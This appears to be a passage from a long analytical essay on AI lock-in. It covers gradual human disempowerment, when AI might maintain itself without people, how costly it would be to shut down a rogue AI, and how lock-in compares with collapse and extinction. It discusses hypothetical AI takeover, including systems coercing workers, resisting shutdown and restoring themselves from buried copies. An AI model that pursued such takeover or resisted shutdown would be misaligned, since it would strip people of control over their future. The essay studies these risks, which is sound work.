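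AI could remove governments' need for their citizens' taxes and labor. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. If it also had AI police, it would have less to fear from protests.

Kulveit and colleagues think a bad economy could damage a healthy government as easily as a healthy government could correct a bad economy, and that a bad government could likewise damage a healthy culture. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend the profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Attempts to fix one part of society could also move the problem to another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy food again,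 but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

People could grow richer while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In a harsher outcome, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the harsher outcome as a chain from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and then to unmet basic needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the chain, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

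Kulveit and colleagues warn that the loss of human influence could be "effectively irreversible", mainly because people would also lose their usual ways of regaining it. Strikes, boycotts and revolutions work because somebody needs the people who take part. In the past, a system that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed, but an automated one might carry on. People might also fail to recognise the harm in time, since the economy could be booming and crime low.

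A country that tried to reverse automation would fall behind rivals that didn't. If its economy grew by 3% a year while an automated rival of the same size grew by 10%, the rival's economy would be almost four times as large after twenty years. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps unless countries adopt them together. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping people's gradual loss of control to AI.

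### Is gradual disempowerment really irreversible?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This matters for reversibility because mass unemployment could lead to bank failures, riots or a war that wrecked chip factories. Any of these might stop the process while people still had some power, though it might do so by causing an ordinary collapse.

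Another weakness is that the argument relies heavily on people being needed. Retired people mostly don't work and can't strike, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions, partly because they vote. Norway earns a lot from oil and gas and is still among the most democratic countries. These cases are only partly reassuring, because Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and pensioners have the support of workers who expect to retire. The cases suggest that good institutions can survive for decades without the need for people that helped to create them, but nobody knows whether they could survive for centuries.

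Sienicki and Sienicki accept that permanent disempowerment is possible but apply a stricter test, under which the loss is permanent only when no realistic way of restoring human influence remains. Handing decisions to AI does not by itself meet this test, because people may still have the right to take those decisions back, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

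The chance of regaining control depends heavily on how quickly people lose the means to do so. Suppose a society has a 5% chance of restoring human influence in the first year. If the chance stayed at 5% a year, half of such societies would succeed within about 14 years, and nearly all would succeed eventually. If it fell by a fifth every year, as AI took over more of the economy and the army, only about 22% would ever succeed, most of them in the first five years.

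### What AI would need to manage without people

The strongest reason to doubt that AI rule would be permanent is that AI systems can't yet maintain themselves. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposes a milestone for when this would change. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), an essay in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Reaching this milestone would take much more than capable software.

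| Need | Work that people do now | What makes it hard to automate |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Build, run and repair power stations and grids | Equipment keeps wearing out, and much of it is outdoors |
| Mines | Extract quartz and metals, and ship them | Something has to be on site at every mine, on several continents |
| Chip factories | Adjust and repair very complicated machines | Much of the skill is tacit knowledge |
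| Robots | Build them and fix them | Robot hands have a poor sense of touch, and parts wear out |
| Everything else | Handle accidents, shortages and new problems | Nobody can list the problems in advance |

In January 2026, Cotra thought that AI might reach this point within five years and was more likely than not to reach it within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation between the two. He thinks the chance of it happening within 20 years is less than 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance that it never happens at 10–20%.

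Lee's main evidence is how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He also thinks that if every worker in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, other people might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of specialists who know which settings keep a particular machine working.

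Cotra replies that companies will train AI on those skills because automating chip production would be very profitable. She also expects AI to become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. She thinks software is the main reason humanoid robots are not yet useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind, especially the hands.

Whether robots could replace the people who keep AI systems running depends heavily on how often the robots need repairs. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million in ten years and 41 million in twelve. That would fit her forecast fairly well if the robots lasted and were as capable as people. But if each robot had to go back to the factory every week, a problem Lee raises,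 10 million robots would need 520 million repairs a year.

Both forecasts are informed guesses. AI has advanced fastest in work done on a computer, which fits Cotra's view of the software but is weak evidence about robot hands and motors. She also mentions another route, in which superintelligent AI designs tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this might take decades even for very capable AI. If these machines came sooner, the number of humanoid robots would matter much less.

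### How much protection does dependence give?

AI systems that killed almost everyone before becoming self-sufficient would eventually stop working too. If one in ten of their chips failed each year and nobody made more, only about 12% would still work after twenty years. Once the systems had failed, any survivors in remote places would face an ordinary collapse. However, Cotra warns that AI systems could take over and stay firmly in control while still relying on people for essential physical work.

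AI systems would not need willing experts for all of this work. In a podcast interview with Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that superintelligent AI could coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. Lee agrees that AI could in theory run a society of people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its orders, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

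History is not very encouraging about whether people could regain control from AI systems that depend on their labor. Planters in the Americas depended entirely on enslaved workers, yet slavery there lasted more than 350 years, and Haiti was the only country where a revolt by enslaved people ended it nationwide. Still, a regime that needs tens of millions of workers has to control all of them, and any of them might sabotage a power line. Cotra is much more worried about AI that needs only thousands or hundreds of workers. A small group that AI systems had coerced, or that had chosen to help them, would then be enough to do the work.

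Dependence on human workers might also protect people from gradual disempowerment. Lee expects robots to do 95–99% of many jobs while people do the rest. If nothing could replace the human share, factories could not expand without hiring people, and wages might rise. But in a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, presumably because so many people are competing for the few remaining tasks.

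Kulveit and colleagues quote a forecast by the researcher Andrew Critch that combines the two routes. Critch sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, most likely by automating enough industries to sustain an economy without people. Such an economy would amount to self-sufficient AI. He expects most of this risk to fall between 2030 and 2040, which is much too early if Lee's median of 50 years is right.

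### What would a forced shutdown cost?

Before AI becomes self-sufficient, people could in principle stop it by cutting off its power or chips. The damage would depend on what else they had to switch off. Closing the largest data centres now would be expensive and could well cause a recession, but farms, hospitals and power grids worked without advanced AI until a few years ago. A shutdown would probably not cause a collapse unless AI systems were so widespread that governments had to disable much of the world's electronics to stop them.

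*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines three extreme measures that a country could, in principle, carry out alone and quickly. The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by a nuclear explosion far above the ground, which can damage electronics over a huge area. The second is shutting down the global internet, and the third is using specialised AI against the rogue systems.

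The electromagnetic pulse would do by far the most harm. In 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, which put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometres away. Researchers disagree about how much damage a modern grid would sustain, but large transformers can take more than a year to replace. Bombs over every continent might therefore cause the near-total failure of industry that Rodriguez considered in her study of collapse. Shutting down the internet would spare the power stations but stop most electronic payments and much of the world's shipping. It would also leave the AI running on computers that still had power. Specialised AI would do the least damage, but it would help only if people could trust it more than the AI it was used against.

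Even a milder failure would be expensive. *The Loss of Control Playbook* estimates that its three-month electricity shortage would cost $2.26 trillion, or about 2% of a year's world output. When countries in that scenario pull AI out of critical infrastructure, public services get worse and unrest grows. The cost estimate gives every missing unit of electricity the same value, so a complete blackout, about ten times as large, would come to about $23 trillion. That is surely far too low, because cities would have little clean water or food after three months without any power.

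Would it ever be right to cause a collapse in order to stop a takeover? Let *q* be the chance that people will lose control for good if they don't act, *s* the chance that a shutdown works, and *c* the share of the future's value that the shutdown itself destroys. If a permanent loss of control destroys all of that value, shutting down is better when

*s* × *q* > *c*.

Suppose the shutdown would certainly cause a collapse and has a 50% chance of working. If survivors have a 95% chance of recovering, as MacAskill estimates, and only the long-term future matters, then *c* is 5%, and the shutdown is worthwhile if *q* is above 10%. But the collapse would also kill billions of people. If their deaths are as bad as losing a quarter of the whole future, as they would be in Thorstad's model at a 20% risk of extinction per century, then *c* is 30% and *q* has to be above 60%. Someone who counts only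 the long-term future would have to cause a collapse on a fairly weak suspicion, which is a good reason to count the deaths too.

Leaders would have to make this decision without knowing *q*, possibly while AI systems were spreading confusion. They would be tempted to wait for proof, but waiting would let AI spread further and make a shutdown more disruptive. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that maintaining fallback systems and human skills would make switching AI off less disruptive. Such preparations would also make a threat to switch it off more believable.

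A shutdown in one country would not be enough if others kept their AI running. Christiano said one of the most likely routes to disaster is that the United States decides AI development is unsafe after a rival already has the technology. He thinks that "our brakes are not good enough" even now, and wants developers to stop training bigger models until companies and governments have built the means to slow down later. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he also wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms immediately.

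## Does AI lock-in differ in kind from other catastrophes?

People could probably recover from most wars and plagues, given enough time. If time would not help under a regime that AI keeps in power, AI lock-in might be a different kind of disaster, and not just one that takes longer to end. The argument for this has six steps:

1. After an ordinary collapse, nothing works to keep people down.
2. The obstacles to recovery stay the same or fade.
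3. The chance that people have recovered therefore keeps growing for as long as some of them survive.
4. A locked-in regime has rulers or AI systems that maintain it, learn from challenges and repair damage.
5. The yearly chance of escaping from it can therefore stay near zero or fall.
6. So waiting helps after a collapse but may not help under lock-in, and this is a difference in kind.

Two invented cases show how much the fifth step matters. In the first, survivors of a collapse have a 0.1% chance of recovering each year. In the second, a new regime has a 5% chance of falling in its first year, but this chance shrinks by a tenth every year as the regime learns. After ten years, there is a 28% chance that the regime has fallen and only a 1% chance that the survivors have recovered. But the chance that the regime ever falls is only about 40%, because its yearly risk soon becomes negligible.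 After about 500 years, the survivors are more likely to have recovered than the regime is to have fallen, and after 5,000 years the chance that they have recovered is 99%.

### Do the obstacles fade after a collapse?

Survivors of an ordinary collapse could also face opponents. A warlord might rob any village that stored grain, and the makers of an engineered disease might release another. But these opponents would probably only slow recovery, because without industry nobody could hold back every group on every continent.

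The claim that obstacles stay the same or fade is weaker. Rodriguez warned that extreme warming would last for hundreds of thousands of years. A fixed obstacle like this still leaves some chance of recovery each year, unless it makes farming impossible. An obstacle that gets worse is more serious because the chance of recovery can run out, as in the regime example.

A shrinking population could fail to recover even if nobody was trying to stop it. At the American fertility rate of 2020, a population roughly halves each century. If the survivors start with a 0.1% yearly chance of recovering, and this chance halves along with their numbers, the chance that they ever recover is only about 13%. This isn't the most likely outcome, because poverty would probably raise birth rates well before the population died out.

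### Can a regime keep getting stronger?

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect a dominant regime to make occasional mistakes but argue that it could learn from each one it noticed and make the next one less likely.

A physics model in *Energy-fed commitment* (Abbas, 2026) illustrates what this learning could do. The model describes a structure that can settle into either of two states, like a ball in one of two valleys. Each time the structure recovers from a knock, its current state becomes harder to leave, as if the valley had grown steeper. In one simulation, a knock flipped the structure 29% of the time without this reinforcement. With it, the figure fell to 21% at the second knock, 7% at the fourth and about 1% at the sixth. After twelve knocks, 43% of the reinforced structures had never flipped, compared with fewer than 2% without reinforcement.

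If the reinforcement keeps growing fast enough, some structures never flip. If it levels off, every structure eventually flips, though the average wait grows exponentially with the level it reaches. In two simulations with different limits, the average wait after levelling off was about 27 knocks in one and about 350 in the other. This is only an analogy, because Abbas is writing about physical structures and assumes the reinforcement from the start.

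A regime's learning would probably level off too. Practice in putting down revolts would not remove a flaw that all its AI systems shared. If the regime in the example above also had a constant 0.001% yearly risk that it couldn't reduce, it would be certain to fall eventually, although this risk alone would take 100,000 years on average to bring it down. Rebels could also learn, and if they improved as fast as the regime, its yearly chance of falling might not shrink at all. The regime could try to prevent this by keeping records of every failed revolt and destroying everyone else's.

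The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a regime's aims would stay the same. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can last indefinitely too, but it "consistently rots". This is a good argument that immortality alone wouldn't keep a regime's values fixed. But software rots mostly because the machines and programs around it change, and programmers have to keep patching it. A regime that controlled the whole world could slow those changes, though it would then handle new situations badly.

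Even perfectly preserved aims can become unclear. If a constitution gives every citizen one vote and citizens later learn to copy their minds, it may be unclear whether each copy gets a vote. Finnveden and colleagues discuss two ways to settle such questions. The regime could have one central interpreter, but an enemy who captured that interpreter would control everything. Or AI systems in different places could each interpret the constitution, but their readings might diverge until they came into conflict. They suggest having several interpreters that settle their differences before anyone acts. This should be fairly easy on Earth, where messages take a fraction of a second, but harder for a regime whose settlements are light years apart.

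Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving alien civilizations aside. Hanson expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. The fifth step of the argument is therefore plausible if it means that the chance of exit could stay very low for a very long time, but much harder to defend if it means that the regime would never end.

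### Extinction is permanent too

Disasters other than AI lock-in could also be permanent. Humanity could never recover from extinction, and nobody would have to maintain that state. Ord describes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia all as "getting locked into a bad set of futures".

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that human extinction may not end civilization permanently. If most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a better than even chance that another species would build a civilization in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Together, these estimates imply at most about a one in four chance that no other civilization ever takes our place. If the replacements would be as valuable as we are,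 preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it seems.

After an AI takeover, MacAskill expects the AI systems to go on building a civilization of their own. A new species would have little chance to build one, and aliens would find the Earth already occupied. An AI takeover could therefore prevent a form of recovery that extinction would allow. This difference matters only to people who care about civilization in general, because those who care about humanity in particular would not regard another species' civilization as a recovery.

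### One scale for every disaster

The rival view is that AI lock-in differs from other disasters only in degree. MacAskill sees no sharp boundary between lock-in and other events with lasting effects. Like Finnveden and colleagues, he treats lock-in as a large fall in uncertainty about the distant future, after which few of the many earlier possibilities remain. Extinction is a lock-in by this definition, and so is an endless cycle of boom and bust, even though no particular boom or regime lasts.

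On this view, we can compare disasters using only the yearly chance of exit. The philosopher Christian Tarsney uses a similar rate in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), which asks whether anyone can predictably improve the far future. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he is concerned with "exogenous nullifying events", later events that cancel a lasting difference. For example, researchers might prevent a pandemic that would have ended civilization, but an asteroid might end it 2,000 years later.

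Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on preventing such a pandemic with spending it on public health in poor countries. In his model of a civilization that spreads through space, prevention does more expected good only if the yearly chance of a later event erasing the difference it made is below about 0.0135%. At that rate, half of all such differences would disappear within about 5,100 years.

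A regime with an even chance of lasting a million years has a yearly chance of exit of about 0.00007%, far below this threshold. A collapse that takes 3,700 years to recover from, the slow end of Rodriguez's more optimistic range, has a yearly chance of exit of 0.027%, which is above it. The second rate is about 390 times the first, but because both are measured on the same scale, researchers can compare very different disasters without first deciding whether a thousand-year dictatorship counts as lock-in.

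### What the exit rate leaves out

Two disasters with the same exit rate can still differ in who has to act to end them. After a collapse, anyone can start rebuilding. A village can build a lathe without anyone else's agreement, and its neighbours can copy it. A dictatorship might take millions of people to overthrow, or it might end because the ruler decides to step down. MacAskill notes that in many central cases of lock-in, the people in power could change society but won't.

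A dictator might have a robot army that obeys him, or one that obeys a constitution he can no longer amend. Both regimes might have a 0.01% chance of ending each year, but only the first dictator could free his subjects by changing his mind. Finnveden and colleagues recognise this difference when they describe institutions that are stable against everything except certain people's decisions.

The rate also doesn't show what happens when people try harder. If survivors of a collapse train twice as many apprentices, they should recover sooner, because physical obstacles such as deep coal seams don't get worse in response. If rebels double their numbers, the regime can double its guards, and the rebels' chance of winning may not change. This reaction is a better reason than permanence for calling the difference one of kind. It would matter even if the regime eventually fell, and it would be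 absent even from a collapse that nobody ever escaped. Warlords are an intermediate case, because they also react to resistance but with less information and a shorter reach.

People might also stop wanting to leave. MacAskill expects that a future dictator could choose the preferences of new generations so that they approved of the regime. Finnveden and colleagues see this as a problem for Ord's definition of lock-in, which requires that key aspects of the future be "almost impossible to change". It is hard to say what people can change if someone designed them not to want to. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision that nobody can undo from the settled view of a thoughtful society that is still open to argument. A country that is almost certain never to bring back slavery has a very low exit rate, but nobody would call this a catastrophe.

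Finally, people might not know that they had lost anything. Survivors of a nuclear war would see the ruins, whereas people who shared a false belief with their AI systems might notice nothing wrong. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models how this could happen when people and AI systems learn from one another. If there are *N* agents, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ measure how much people and AI trust each other, the critical point is

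(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ = 1.

The group's belief moved towards the truth when the left side was 0.9, but the group settled on a false belief in all 15 simulations when it was 1.1. With 101 agents, trust of 0.1 in each direction is enough to reach the critical point, and with 10,001 agents, 0.01 is enough. Real people also learn from the world directly and disagree with one another, so these numbers are not forecasts. But people in a group like this would not discover the mistake by asking one another, because they would all agree.

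Even someone who prefers a single scale needs to know how a disaster makes recovery difficult to estimate its exit rate, because two societies that look equally powerless today could have very different prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that the loss is permanent. Proving that requires explaining why every realistic way back would stay closed.

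The table compares six disasters in these terms. The last column is my judgement, especially for the three AI disasters, since none of them has happened.

| Disaster | What people would have to restore | What resists them | How the yearly chance of exit might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Farming, industry, government and much of the population | Cold and darkness for up to about ten years, then lost skills | Rises as the sky clears, then holds steady unless skills or numbers keep falling |
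| Engineered pandemic | Much of the population, including specialists | The disease, and its makers if they can strike again | Rises once the outbreaks stop |
| Extreme warming | Reliable harvests | Heat that lasts for hundreds of thousands of years | Stays low, or rises slowly as people adapt |
| AI-enabled dictatorship | Political freedom | Rulers, and the AI systems that enforce their orders | May start high and fall as the rulers fix weaknesses, but could rise if the regime splits |
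| AI takeover | Human control over the future | AI systems that plan ahead | Probably falls steeply once AI can maintain itself |
| Gradual disempowerment | Influence over the economy, the state and culture | At first only cost and habit, later institutions that no longer need people | Starts high and falls as people lose ways to push back |

Extreme warming could outlast any regime in history, but farmers could move or plant other crops without the climate reacting to stop them. Gradual disempowerment is the hardest to classify because the obstacle to recovery changes over time. *Position*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues, uses "AI lock-in" for a condition in which people rely so heavily on AI that they lose skills and become vulnerable if it is unavailable. At that stage, the dependence can persist without anyone preventing people from relearning the skills. Later, companies and governments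 that no longer needed people might refuse to give work or power back to them. There may be no particular year in which ordinary dependence becomes lock-in.

### Could a collapse free people from a locked-in regime?

Disasters have helped end regimes before. In November 1970, a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what was then East Pakistan. The military government's slow response angered voters, who gave a Bengali party a landslide victory the next month. After a war, the region became independent as Bangladesh in 1971. But those voters had an election, and the Indian army joined the war on their side. Foreign armies also ended Nazi rule after twelve years, though Hitler had meant it to last a thousand. Famine alone did not bring down the North Korean government in the 1990s. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies and would not need to hold elections.

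Some disasters would strengthen the regime. Finnveden and colleagues point out that large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten civilization mainly because dust would block the sunlight for a few years. Crops would fail, but AI systems don't need food, and they could run on nuclear power or stored fuel. A pandemic would also leave them unharmed. After any of these disasters, there would be fewer people to resist the regime, and the survivors might depend on it for food.

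A disaster that harmed machines more than people would be a better opportunity. An extreme solar storm, a war between two parts of the regime, or a software flaw shared by all its systems might do this. People would still be in danger if AI had been running the farms and water supply. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a society can recover from collapse and still be permanently disempowered, so rebuilding the farms and waterworks would not by itself make people free.

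The outcome would depend partly on whether the regime or the people recovered first. Suppose a disaster breaks the regime's control everywhere, and the regime needs two years on average to repair its systems, while people need ten to organise well enough to hold it off. If each side's chance of finishing stays constant from year to year, people finish first about one time in six. If the disaster also destroys the chip factories, so that repairs take fifty years on average, people finish first about five times in six.

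Disasters this severe would be rare. If one came every 10,000 years on average and people won their freedom one time in six, half of such regimes would end this way within about 42,000 years. This would be little help to anyone alive when the regime took power, but almost no regime would last a million years. To last that long, a regime would have to prevent nearly all such disasters or almost always recover before its subjects did.

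Natural disasters alone make this standard hard to meet. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate from *The Precipice* that natural disasters carry about a 1 in 10,000 risk of existential catastrophe this century. At that rate, a regime as vulnerable as humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a million years, so it would have to be less vulnerable than humanity is now to have an even chance. Finnveden and colleagues think an AI civilization would be, because it could keep copies of everything it needed in many places and deflect asteroids.

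However, the regime would get little practice at handling disasters. Police can learn from frequent protests, but a regime that faced one global disaster in 10,000 years would have to prepare by simulating others. In Abbas's model, if reinforcement fades quickly enough between shocks, it levels off and the structure eventually flips. A regime with perfect records might not forget its lessons, but it could still let its spare parts decay or decide drills were a waste of money.

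A fallen regime might also come back if it had buried copies of its AI systems with instructions for restarting them. The copies would be useless without advanced chips, which would probably be among the last products to return after a deep collapse. By then, unmaintained hard drives would probably have failed, though the regime could have used more durable storage. A longer collapse would therefore make the regime less likely to return, but it would also kill more people and leave more time for skills to disappear.

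The survivors might even restart the regime. If its rulers had designed people to approve of their rule, those people might repair the machines that had governed them. People who had never approved might do the same if they were hungry and only the regime had known how to feed them.
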